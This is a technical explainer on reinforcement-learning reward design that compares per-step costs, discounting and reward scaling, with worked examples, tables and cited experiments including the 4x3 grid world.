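Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus includes a fixed reward at every step, which makes longer episodes attractive. For a choice among N actions, entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from a uniformly random policy, so the fixed reward is α log N. In the chain, where actions are numbers between −1 and 1, it is α log 2.

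The KL penalty still acts token by token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, each token changes a running reward by β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that when γ = 1, penalising the divergence at every state amounts to penalising it once over the whole sequence. The exact solution above then applies, so two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, whatever their lengths. Yu and colleagues' findings on episode length therefore do not apply directly to KL penalties.

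### Reward scale and ease of learning

Reward scale can affect whether an algorithm finds the optimal policy, even when it doesn't change what that policy is. Henderson and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a range of factors for DDPG, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate how good each action is. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01. The results varied between tasks and changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. They take this as a sign that deep networks and gradient-based training are the cause.

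Researchers have not agreed on a best factor for scaling rewards. Earlier studies recommended 0.1 for DDPG, but *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found much higher returns on the same robot with no rescaling.

One possible mechanism is weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. Multiplying rewards by 0.01 makes squared errors in the value estimates 10,000 times smaller but leaves the penalty unchanged. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018) notes that this penalty can be negligible or can outweigh the value errors, depending on the size of the rewards. Henderson and colleagues list weight decay among the DDPG settings, so it may have contributed to the failures at small scales, though they did not test this.

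The discount factor also affects which reward scale is easiest to learn from. The return from a constant reward is proportional to the effective horizon, so lengthening the horizon also gives the network larger numbers to estimate. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) accordingly finds that the same rewards may need a different multiplier when the discount factor changes. If training fails after an increase in γ, the cause may be the size of the returns rather than the longer horizon.

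Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of reward scaling in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. Their agent adjusts a search algorithm as the algorithm looks for a hidden string of n bits. At each step, the reward is the improvement in the number of correct bits minus the number of candidate strings the algorithm evaluated. They trained agents with this reward and with the same reward divided by n. For any given n, the division multiplies every reward by the same constant, and the learning algorithm, a double deep Q-network, had no entropy bonus, so both versions have the same optimal policies. They trained each version ten times per problem size, with γ = 0.99.

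The table gives the average number of evaluations (lower is better) needed by the best policies found during training and by a near-optimal policy from earlier work.

| n | Original reward | Reward divided by n | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 271 | 255 | 246 |
| 100 | 644 | 584 | 531 |
| 200 | 1,409 | 1,364 | 1,122 |
| 300 | 2,500 | 2,078 | 1,725 |

At n = 300, dividing the rewards by n reduced the excess over the near-optimal policy from 45% to 20%. This gain must come from the learning process, because dividing the whole reward by n does not change the balance between improvement and evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues instead suggest that the original reward pushes the agent towards settings that use few evaluations. But their training records at n = 100 support the learning explanation. With the original reward, the policy hardly changed from the start, while with the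 smaller reward it varied early on, as one would expect from an agent that is exploring.

Rescaling did not make training stable. At n = 100, using smaller rewards raised the share of tested policies that performed close to a standard benchmark from 5% to 29%, measured over the whole of training. In the last quarter of training, the share with smaller rewards was 9%, because the agents had lost good policies they found early on.

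## What a per-step cost does that discounting does not

Unlike multiplying every reward by a positive number, subtracting a fixed number from every reward can change the best behaviour, but only if the task can end.

### Constant shifts

Suppose a designer adds a constant d to every reward. In a continuing task, every policy collects the extra d at every step forever, so every policy's return changes by

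d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1−γ)

and the ranking stays the same. A per-step cost is a shift of d = −c. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.04, it lowers every return by 4, and the agent can do nothing to reduce the loss. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) gives this proof and concludes that scaling and shifting the rewards, in any combination, leave the optimal policy unchanged. The proof only works if every policy goes on collecting the constant forever.

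In an episodic task, a per-step cost reduces the return at every step until the episode ends, so a policy that finishes sooner loses less. Without discounting, a cost of 0.04 per step reduces the return by 0.2 for a policy that finishes in 5 steps and by 2 for one that finishes in 50. If the longer policy's return was higher by less than 1.8 before the cost, it is now lower.

A constant added to every reward can also be too small to change the optimal policy. One exercise in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Exam Prep 4 Solutions* has a grid with exits worth +100 and +1 and a discount factor of 0.5. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because exiting is still worth far more than staying in the grid. Replacing every reward with −1 changes the policy so that the agent heads for the nearest exit.

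### The implied terminal bonus

To see how large a shift has to be, take a policy that pays c for T steps and then uses an exit worth R. As in the corridor, the move into the exit gives only the exit's reward, so an exit k moves away has T = k − 1. The return is

G = −c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T R

G = −c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) + γ^T R

G = γ^T (R + c/(1−γ)) − c/(1−γ)

The final term, −c/(1−γ), is the same for every policy, including one that never leaves, so it does not affect their ranking. The remaining terms are the return in a task with no per-step cost, where every exit is worth an extra c/(1−γ), the implied terminal bonus.

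The bonus applies to good and bad exits alike. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.04, the bonus is 4, so the corridor's exits of +1 and −1 are in effect worth +5 and +3. The +1 exit is still worth 2 more, but the agent now has a reason to take the −1 exit, especially if it is much closer.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains the same effect in terms of reward shaping, a way of giving an agent hints without changing its optimal policy. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state. If every ordinary state has the potential c/(1−γ), the addition at each ordinary step is −c, the same as a per-step cost. But terminal states must have a potential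 of zero, so proper shaping also subtracts c/(1−γ) when the agent exits. A plain per-step cost omits this subtraction, which makes every exit better by that amount. Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts overlooked the condition on terminal states.

A designer who wants a step cost only to aid learning can therefore cancel its effect on the optimal policy by subtracting c/(1−γ) from every exit. In the corridor, the exits would become −3 and −5. However, Müller and Kudenko warn that large negative amounts at every terminal state can steer exploration away from all of them, including the goal.

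The sign of the bonus reverses if each step brings a reward. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) find in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that, in deterministic tasks where every ordinary step gives the same reward r, a discounting agent does better to finish sooner if the terminal state is worth more than r/(1−γ) and to stay if it is worth less. In one of the exam exercises, an agent can move between two states forever, earning +1 per move, or take an exit worth 100 from one of them. In the answer key, it leaves when γ = 0.5 and stays forever when γ = 1. By the threshold, the switch comes at γ = 0.99, where 1/(1−γ) equals 100.

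### Break-even length in the corridor

The corridor can now be solved. Without discounting, the walk to the +1 exit returns 1 − cT and the near exit returns −1. The agent gives up and takes the −1 exit when cT is greater than 2, so the break-even length is

T = 2/c

This is 50 steps at c = 0.04, the per-step cost in Gao's grid, and 5 steps at c = 0.4. The exit is one move further, because the last move has no cost.

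With discounting, write b for the bonus c/(1−γ). The near exit is in effect worth b − 1 immediately, and the far exit is worth b + 1 after T steps. They tie when γ^T (b + 1) = b − 1, which gives

T = ln((b+1)/(b−1)) / ln(1/γ)

| γ | Break-even at c = 0.04 | Break-even at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never gives up | 4.8 steps |
| 0.97 | 63.9 steps | 4.9 steps |
| 0.99 | 50.8 steps | 5.0 steps |
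| 1 | 50 steps | 5 steps |

At γ = 0.99, the agent switches to the near exit at 51 penalized steps with the smaller cost and at 5 with the larger one, almost the same as without discounting. Multiplying the cost by ten divides the break-even length by ten, while lengthening the effective horizon from 100 steps to infinity barely changes it.

In the top row, the agent never gives up on the far exit, even though its horizon is ten steps and the exit could be hundreds of steps away. At γ = 0.9 and c = 0.04, paying the per-step cost forever adds up to a discounted loss of only 0.4, while the near exit gives −1. Even pacing up and down forever is therefore better than taking the near exit, and walking to the far exit is slightly better still. In general, the agent considers the −1 exit only if c is greater than 1 − γ. Lowering γ can therefore make an agent more persistent, because most of the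 costs of a long walk are far in the future and a short-sighted agent gives them little weight.

Multiplying all the rewards and the cost by m leaves every entry in the table unchanged, because m cancels in the fraction inside the logarithm. With exits of +10 and −10 and a cost of 0.4, the undiscounted break-even length is 20/0.4 = 50 steps, as before. Raising only the cost to 0.4 reduces it to 5 steps.

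### When giving up costs nothing

Many tasks have an exit worth zero, such as switching off or declining to answer. Suppose the agent can quit for 0 or walk T steps to a goal worth R, where R is positive. With discounting and no per-step cost, quitting is never better, because reaching the goal returns γ^T R, which is always above zero. With an undiscounted per-step cost c, reaching the goal returns R − cT, which is negative when T > R/c. For R = 1 and c = 0.04, the agent quits if the goal is more than 25 steps away.

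The main difference is that a discount factor shrinks the value of a distant success towards zero, while a per-step cost can push it below zero. Any exit that avoids further costs then becomes attractive.

If the designer uses both a discount and a per-step cost, the break-even length is ln(1 + R(1−γ)/c)/ln(1/γ). For the same goal and cost, this is 22.2 steps at γ = 0.99 and 11.9 at γ = 0.9, so here a lower γ makes the agent give up sooner, the opposite of its effect on the −1 exit. This happens because most of the costs come before the reward, so discounting shrinks them less. Over 25 undiscounted steps, the costs add up to 1 and cancel the reward. At γ = 0.99, the reward shrinks to 0.78, but the costs shrink only to 0.89.

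Step costs already incurred do not affect the agent's choice. After ten steps of a 25-step walk, only 15 remain, so continuing to the goal is worth more than it was at the start. An agent that starts the walk will therefore quit midway only if something sets it back, such as a slip or a blocked path.

Another of the exam exercises involves a choice among several exits. A casino charges $1 for each roll of a die. After each roll, the player can stop and collect the number shown in dollars, or pay to roll again. There is no discounting. If the player stops on anything above 3, rolling again is worth

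−1 + (3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3

where each low roll counts as 3, the value of continuing. The best policy is to stop on 4, 5 or 6 and roll again on 1 or 2, and a 3 is a tie. If rolls were free, the player would keep going until a 6 came up. The cost makes worse exits acceptable.

Discounting can produce the same policy in this game. If rolls are free but each one multiplies later payments by 0.75, rolling again is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, and the player stops on the same numbers. The two policies differ if the casino pays ten times the number shown. The discounting player's policy stays the same, since every payment is multiplied by the same factor. The player who pays $1 per roll now rolls until a 6 comes up, because $1 is small compared with a possible gain of $10.

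### When the goal is the only exit

There is a common case in which a goal reward and a step cost are interchangeable. Suppose an episode can end only at the goal. One designer gives +1 for reaching it and nothing on the way, and another gives nothing for reaching it and charges 1 per step. Both use the same γ below 1. If the agent arrives after T steps, the returns are

γ^T with the goal reward

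−(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) with the step cost

The return under the step cost equals (G − 1)/(1 − γ), where G is the return under the goal reward. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number do not change a ranking, whether of single returns or of averages. So when T is random, both designers' agents rank policies by E[γ^T], with γ^T counted as 0 for a run that never arrives.

*Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory* (2025) proves a relation of this kind between discounted value and the number of steps until the agent first reaches its target. *Optimal strategies for the growth of dual-seeded lattice structures* (2025) examines what happens as γ approaches 1, using an expansion that begins

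E[γ^T] = 1 − (1−γ)E[T] + ½(1−γ)²E[T(T−1)] − …

When 1−γ is small enough, the second term dominates, and the best policy has the lowest average arrival time. An agent with an undiscounted step cost also minimises it, so all the versions agree in this limit. The next term is positive and grows with the spread of T, so among policies with the same average arrival time, a discounting agent prefers the one whose arrival time varies more.

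An agent can learn much faster from one reward function than from another with the same optimal policy. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared the goal reward and the step cost on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, and the agent learned faster with the step cost. With a goal reward and estimates that start at zero, the agent gets no guidance until it happens to reach the goal. A step cost lowers the estimate for each action the agent tries, which pushes it towards actions it has not tried. The difference in value between the best action and the next best was also larger with the step cost, at 0.0485 compared with 0.0024 for the goal reward. The ratio of about 20 matches the formulas above, since 1/(1−γ) = 20.

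### Failures and traps

Discounting and a per-step cost can favor different routes when an episode can also end in failure. Suppose a safe route reaches the goal in 20 steps, and a shortcut takes 5 steps but half the time ends the episode in failure, with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of +1, the safe route is worth 0.82 and the shortcut 0.48, so the agent takes the safe route. Replacing the goal reward with a cost of 1 per step makes the safe route worth −18.2 and the shortcut −4.9. The agent then takes the shortcut, because failure ends the costs just as success does. With no discounting, a step cost of 1 and a goal reward of R, the agent takes the safe route only if R is above 30.

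*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) treats discounting as a chance of stopping at each step, in tasks where the agent can either reach a target or fail. Maximising the discounted goal reward is then the same as maximising the chance of reaching the target before either failure or the random stop. Failure and delay therefore both reduce the agent's expected reward. Under a pure step cost, failing early instead spares the agent the cost of the remaining steps.

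A trap has the opposite effect, because the agent is stuck but the episode goes on. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) gives the examples of steep slopes for outdoor robots and staircases for indoor ones. It shows that with an undiscounted step cost, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. A trapped robot incurs the step cost forever, so any chance of a trap makes the expected cost infinite. With discounting, neither a step cost nor a goal reward gives this guarantee, since the total discounted step cost of being trapped forever is at most c/(1−γ).

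A discounting agent may accept a high risk of being trapped. Suppose one plan reaches the goal in 30 steps for certain, and another reaches it in 5 steps with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent trapped. At γ = 0.9, the certain plan is worth 0.042 and the risky plan 0.059, so the agent chooses the risky plan. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.74 and 0.095, and it chooses the certain plan. Koenig and Liu's Selective State-Deletion Method eliminates the problem and works with standard planning software.

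Their guarantee holds only if the trap does not end the episode. Engineers often stop a simulation when the robot falls over or gets stuck, to save computing time. With a per-step cost, stopping there spares the agent all later costs, which gives it a reason to enter a trap it would otherwise always avoid.

Yin and colleagues construct an example in which a discounting agent circles forever even though each lap has a negative total reward. Each lap gives a reward of −1 followed by a reward of γ, and taking the exit after the first step gives −1. At γ = 0.99, each lap adds −0.01 to the undiscounted total, so the total falls without limit if the agent keeps circling, while leaving gives a total of −2. But the discounted values from the start are −1 for circling and −1.99 for leaving, so the agent never leaves. Because one of the rewards is γ itself, this happens however close γ is to 1. They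 fix it by giving the terminal state a value of 2/γ. A small per-step cost also works, because leaving ends the cost, which acts as a bonus for exiting. At γ = 0.99, anything above about 0.0101 per step is enough, if the cost also applies on the last step.

### Uncertain durations and time lotteries

Discounting and an undiscounted step cost can also lead to different choices when success is certain but its timing is not. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in exactly 10 steps, or take a gamble with an even chance of arriving in 1 step or 21. The gamble takes 11 steps on average.

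| Objective | Exactly 10 steps | 1 or 21 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward of 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.505 | Gamble |
| Cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −6.5 | −5.0 | Gamble |
| Cost of 1 per step, no discounting | −10 | −11 | Certainty |

The agent gambles because of the discount factor, not because of the choice between a reward and a cost. At γ = 0.9, arriving 9 steps early raises the value of the goal by 0.55, while arriving 11 steps late lowers it by only 0.24. The curve γ^T flattens as T grows, so each extra step of delay lowers the value by less than the one before. Koenig and Liu describe this gambling as being "optimistic in the face of uncertainty". The effect weakens as γ rises, and above about 0.98 the agent chooses the certain option.

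Economists call a choice like this a time lottery, meaning a fixed prize with a random payment date. In their standard model, a person maximises expected discounted utility, which has the same form as the discounted goal reward. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger et al., 2020) shows that such a person always prefers a random date to a known date equal to its average. Almost all the subjects in the paper's experiment violated this prediction at least once.

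The working paper *Time Lotteries* (2014, revised 2018) describes an experiment with 197 people. One question offered a choice between $15 in two weeks and $15 at a random date, with a 75% chance of one week and a 25% chance of five weeks. The average wait is two weeks either way. On the first question, 56% of subjects in the version with short delays and 66% in the version with long delays chose the less risky date. The standard model requires subjects to choose the riskier date every time, but over five such questions only 9.9% did so with short delays and 2.9% with long delays. Subjects chose the random dates less often when the delays were longer, although longer delays should have made those dates more attractive.

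These results do not show that people always dislike uncertain timing. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) notes that in the version with long delays, only 12.4% of subjects always chose the safer date, so most people's choices were mixed. Pan (2022), in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, cites one survey in which a majority of business owners and managers preferred the uncertain date, and another of 146 managers that found the reverse. DeJarnette and colleagues also cite evidence that foraging animals tend to prefer variable delays.

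An undiscounted step cost doesn't match an aversion to uncertain timing either. The agent in the table chose certainty only because the gamble took longer on average. If the gamble were between 1 and 19 steps, the average would be 10 and the agent would be indifferent.

The working paper applies a further function φ to the discounted value before averaging, and proves that a person avoids random dates if and only if φ is more concave than the logarithm. The logarithm of γ^T is −T ln(1/γ), which is an undiscounted cost of ln(1/γ) per step, or about 0.105 at γ = 0.9. An undiscounted step cost therefore makes an agent neutral toward random dates, while discounting makes it risk-seeking.

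In this model, avoiding random dates conflicts with another plausible preference, which DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. When a coin toss decides which of two prizes a person receives, and each prize is paired with one of two dates, a stochastically impatient person wants the larger prize paired with the earlier date. Pan shows that the two preferences can coexist if the discount rate rises with delay.

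A designer who wants an agent to finish at a predictable time needs each step to cost more than the one before. Suppose the first step costs 1 and the cost rises by a ninth at every step, which is the same as dividing by γ = 0.9. Ten certain steps then cost 16.8 in total, while an even chance of 1 or 19 steps costs 29.3 on average, so the agent chooses the certain ten steps even though both options average ten steps. The state must include the number of steps so far, because the cost depends on it.

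## Step costs that are too large, too small or of the wrong sign

Designers usually add a step cost because they want the agent to finish quickly. Gao, for example, justifies the −0.04 in her grid by saying that reaching any square takes time and energy. A step cost is also easy to write. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends a reward of −1 per step until a robot reaches its goal, because the designer only has to recognise success, not know how to achieve it. Agents also often learn faster from a step cost than from a reward given only at the goal.

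### Why a step cost can speed up learning

An agent that gets no reward until it happens to reach the goal may wander for a very long time. Suppose it must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Choosing at random, it needs about 2.1 million steps on average.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, examined this problem for Q-learning in tasks where each action always has the same result. They showed that a simple change to the task's rewards or to the agent's starting estimates prevents learning time from growing exponentially with the size of the task, as earlier work had concluded it often does. With a cost of 1 per action and estimates that start at zero, the number of steps the agent needs to reach a goal grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states. Sowerby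 and colleagues give the bound as the number of actions times n², up to a constant factor. For the 20-choice task, which has 21 states, the number of actions times n² is 882.

The n³ bound cannot be improved in general. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a task in which any agent that starts without knowledge may need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 35,990 for 60 states. They also show that an agent that keeps a map of where it has been never does worse than plain Q-learning, and in some tasks needs only about n² steps. A step cost removes the exponential delay, but it doesn't make exploration as efficient as possible.

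The benefit depends on where the estimates start. Estimates of zero are too low for a goal reward but too high for a step cost, so only the step cost pushes the agent towards untried actions. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) states more generally that estimates below the true values can lead to exponential learning times, while estimates above them keep the time polynomial when actions have fixed results. A designer can therefore keep the goal reward and start the estimates high, which gives the agent a similar push to explore without changing what any exit is worth. Koenig and Simmons list both step costs and high starting estimates as remedies in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*.

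In Sowerby and colleagues' 60-state chain, adding a goal reward of 1 to the step cost made little difference. It raised the gap in value between the best action and the next best only from 0.0485 to 0.0509, and the agent learned about as fast as with the step cost alone. The increase of 0.0024 equals the gap the goal reward produces alone, because returns add up and both rewards favor the same action.

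Rewards along the way can speed up learning further, but they can also slow it. When Sowerby and colleagues gave every third state in the chain a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly than with just the step cost and goal reward. It learned faster when the rewards increased towards the goal. *Tiered Reward* (2022), which sorts states into tiers and gives better tiers higher rewards, also reports faster learning than with a cost of 1 per step and +1 at the goal.

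*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) supports the exploration argument with a neural-network experiment. The agent drives an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The valley was extended to make the exit harder to find. When the only reward was +1 at the exit, returning the car to its starting point at random moments helped the agent learn because it cut short unproductive trips. With −1 per step, these resets made little difference, and the most frequent ones did some harm. Zhou and colleagues explain that the step cost gives the agent information on every move, so finding the exit is no longer the main obstacle.

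### A constant cost on real robots

Vasan and colleagues tested the step cost on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. They compared it with two other designs, training 30 agents per design on an easy and a hard version of the task:

| Design | Reward | End of episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
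| Step cost | −1 per step | On reaching the target almost at rest |

Agents with the step cost learned more slowly and less steadily than the others, so a step cost doesn't speed up learning relative to every alternative. But their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they did about as well on the easy version as agents trained on that reward, and better on the hard one.

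However, the designs differ in more than their rewards. Only the step-cost version required the arm to arrive almost at rest, which may explain why its agents were better at staying on the target.

The researchers then trained four real robots from camera images with a reward of −1 per step: two arms and two small wheeled robots. All four learned their tasks, with five training runs each. The paper says this took two to three hours, although it lists between 1.1 and 4.4 hours of robot experience. On the two arms, the researchers also trained policies with a guiding reward. The step-cost policies were only slightly faster than these but stayed on target longer.

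Success depended on the time limit, after which the researchers moved the robot to a new starting position. A short limit may give the robot too little time to reach the target, while a long one can leave it stuck somewhere uninformative. In simulation, agents learned better when the limit let an untrained policy hit the target more often. The researchers therefore looked for a limit that gave at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. For one arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds each gave about 13 hits, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8.

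In this design, the episode continues after a timeout with the same target. Step costs still accrue, and the time the reset takes is also deducted from the return. In the paper's example, an agent exceeds a 100-step limit three times, loses 20 for each reset, and then reaches the target in 25 steps, for a return of −385. If the first timeout had ended the episode, the return would have been −100, so failing would have scored better than reaching the target later.

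Because reaching the target is the only way to end an episode, scaling the step cost and the reset penalty by the same factor rescales every reward equally and doesn't change which policy is best. The designer has to get the size of the step cost right when the agent can end the episode some other way.

### The 4×3 grid

The best-known example of this is the grid in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Gao's notes use the same grid upside down. In the textbook's version, the agent starts at the bottom left:

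| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | Exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | Wall | | Exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | Start | | | |

Each move has a 10% chance of slipping to each side, as in Gao's notes, and an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted. All other squares give the same living reward, the fixed reward for each non-final step. A step cost of 0.04 is a living reward of −0.04.

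The editions assign rewards differently. In the third edition, the agent receives the reward of each square it occupies, including the first. The newer convention, which Hahsler's *MDP* implements in code, assigns rewards to moves, and the move into an exit gives only the exit's reward. Every run therefore has one fewer living reward. With a living reward of −0.04, this raises the value of every non-exit square by 0.04 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The best policy is also the same under both conventions for any other living reward, so the thresholds are identical.

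Without discounting, an agent with any living reward above zero never leaves, since the total grows without limit. In most squares it can move in any direction, but at (3,3), next to the +1 exit, it must head left, and at (3,2) and (4,1), next to the −1 exit, it must head directly away. (Coordinates give the column, then the row.) A designer who types 0.04 instead of −0.04 gets this policy. With γ = 0.99, a living reward of 0.005 adds up to only 0.5 even if collected forever, so the agent would still go to the +1 exit.

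If the step cost is zero, as in Sutton and Barto's maze, any policy that is certain to eventually reach the +1 exit is optimal.

When the reward per step is negative, the best policy changes eight times as the step cost rises. The results below come from solving the grid's value equations. Each row compares two choices by the average number of moves to an exit and the chance that it is the −1 exit.

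| Switch at a cost of | Square | Slower choice | Quicker choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0221 | (4,1) | Down, into the wall: 20.3 moves, 0% | Left: 10.3 moves, 11.1% |
| 0.0274 | (3,2) | Left, into the wall: 11.3 moves, 0% | Up: 2.3 moves, 12.3% |
| 0.0448 | (3,1) | Left, the long way round: 8.4 moves, 2.6% | Up, the shortcut: 4.1 moves, 12.2% |
| 0.0850 | (2,1) | Left: 7.9 moves, 1.4% | Right: 5.1 moves, 13.5% |
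| 0.4526 | (4,1) | Left: 4.5 moves, 23.1% | Up, into the −1 exit: 1.5 moves, 91.2% |
| 0.7311 | (1,1) | Up: 6.3 moves, 3.6% | Right: 5.9 moves, 18.9% |
| 1.5643 | (3,1) | Up: 3.5 moves, 21.1% | Right, towards the −1 exit: 2.6 moves, 89.2% |
| 1.6497 | (3,2) | Up: 2.3 moves, 12.3% | Right, into the −1 exit: 1.4 moves, 90.9% |

Every switch happens for the same reason. The quicker choice saves moves but makes the −1 exit more likely, and ending there instead of at the +1 exit loses 2. The agent switches when

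c × (moves saved) = 2 × (added chance of the −1 exit)

For example, the shortcut from (3,1) saves 4.29 moves and adds 9.6 percentage points of risk. The added risk reduces the expected reward by 0.192, so the agent takes the shortcut once the step cost exceeds 0.192/4.29 = 0.0448.

When the step cost is below 0.0221, the agent takes no risks. At (4,1), it keeps moving down into the outer wall until it happens to slip left, which takes ten attempts on average. Moving left would be much quicker, but one slip in the wrong direction would put it in the −1 exit. With too small a cost, the agent reaches the goal but wastes a great deal of time avoiding small risks.

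**Cost of 0.04.** The agent no longer moves into walls to stay safe, but at (3,1) it still takes the long way round. From the start, it ends in the −1 exit in 1.4% of runs and takes 6.7 moves on average. Raising the cost from this standard value to 0.045 would be enough to make the agent take the shortcut from (3,1).

When each step costs between 0.0850 and 0.4278, the agent takes the shortest route to the +1 exit from every square and accepts the risk of slipping into the −1 exit. Two routes from the start are equally short, and the agent goes up first because that route stays farther from the −1 exit.

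When the step cost is above 1.6284, the agent goes to the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit. Once the cost passes 1.6497, runs from the start state end at the −1 exit 89% of the time. The average run takes 5.0 moves, only 1.7 fewer than at a cost of 0.04.

The boundaries in the last two headings come from the textbook, and two of them differ slightly from the calculation. The band that the textbook ends at 0.4278 extends to 0.4526, and the agent at (3,2) does not turn towards the −1 exit until the cost reaches 1.6497. Gao says the agent heads for the +1 exit from (3,2) at every cost above 1.6284, which is correct only up to 1.6497. The total number of policies agrees with the textbook, which illustrates four and mentions six others.

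A hard deadline can also make the agent take the shortcut. In the textbook's example, an agent at (3,1) with only three moves left must go straight for the +1 exit to have any chance of reaching it, but with 100 moves left it can take the safe route. With a fixed step cost, the best move depends only on the square, but a deadline makes it depend on the time remaining too.

Lowering the discount factor can have the opposite effect to raising the step cost. Zhou and colleagues studied a larger grid in which wind can blow the agent off a cliff, which brings a heavy penalty and a return to the start. Lower discount factors made the best route longer and kept it further from the cliff. The penalty can come soon while the goal is far away, so heavier discounting shrinks the reward for arriving more than the penalty. Lowering γ to make an agent faster could therefore make it slower and more cautious.

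### Larger exit rewards need a larger cost

If the exits are worth +10 and −10, the difference between them is 20 and every threshold is ten times as high. The agent takes no risks at step costs below 0.221, begins to take the shortcut from (3,1) at 0.448, and at costs above 16.5 heads for the nearest exit from every square.

If a designer makes the exit rewards ten times as large but leaves the step cost at 0.04, the agent follows the same policy as it would with a cost of 0.004 in the original grid and goes back to walking into walls.

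Sowerby and colleagues searched for rewards that would teach this grid's intended policy quickly. They found a step cost of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a penalty of 1 for the bad exit. With these rewards, the agent's preferred action matched the intended policy on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the original rewards. In a separate test, they gave each square a random reward between −1 and 1. The intended policy was optimal for only about 5,000 of 10 million such reward functions.

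### Choosing the size of the cost

The step cost should be small enough that the break-even length is comfortably longer than any run the agent ought to finish. With exits of +1 and −1, a cost of 0.04 gives a break-even length of 50 moves, so if some good runs take 200 moves, the cost has to be below 0.01.

The margin should allow for an agent that is still learning. Hahsler simulated a randomly generated policy on the 4×3 grid with a cost of 0.04 per move. The policy never reached an exit from the start square, so all 1,000 runs scored −4 at the 100-move limit. A learner that behaved like this would do better by taking the −1 exit as soon as it found it, even though a skilled agent needs fewer than seven moves to reach the goal. An agent can therefore learn to take the −1 exit early in training even when the cost suits the final policy, and if it then stops exploring, it may never discover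 the better policy.

The step cost also determines how many extra moves the agent will make to avoid failure. When the exit rewards differ by 2, each percentage point of risk lowers the expected return by 0.02, so at c = 0.04 the agent will accept at most half an extra move to avoid it. A designer who would accept five extra moves for each percentage point should set the step cost at 0.004.

Sometimes a step cost high enough to make the agent hurry also makes it attractive to give up and take the bad exit. The designer can then make that exit worse. Changing its reward from −1 to −9 increases the difference between the exits from 2 to 10, which raises the break-even length at c = 0.04 from 50 moves to 250. But this change also makes the agent more cautious. In the 4×3 grid, it has the same effect as cutting the step cost to 0.008, so the agent again moves into walls to avoid slipping into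 the bad exit.

### Tasks that repeat

When an agent starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes the last, each step it spends on one attempt delays the next. The right step cost is then the highest average reward per step that the agent could achieve.

Suppose one method earns 1 in 10 steps and another earns 1.5 in 20. The first averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.075, so over 20 steps the quick method earns 2 and the slow one 1.5. But an agent that maximises the undiscounted reward of a single attempt chooses the slow method. Charging for every step can correct this:

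| Cost per step | Quick method | Slow method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Slow |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Slow |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | Quick |
| 0.12 | −0.2 | −0.9 | Quick, or quit if quitting is worth 0 |

With only these two methods, any cost above 0.05 makes the agent choose the quick one. A cost of 0.1 also works when there are other methods to choose from. If ρ is the best achievable average reward per step, every method has R/T ≤ ρ, where R is its expected reward and T its expected number of steps. So R − ρT is at most zero, and only the best methods reach zero. A per-step cost above ρ makes the value of even the best method negative, so an agent that can quit without penalty will do so.

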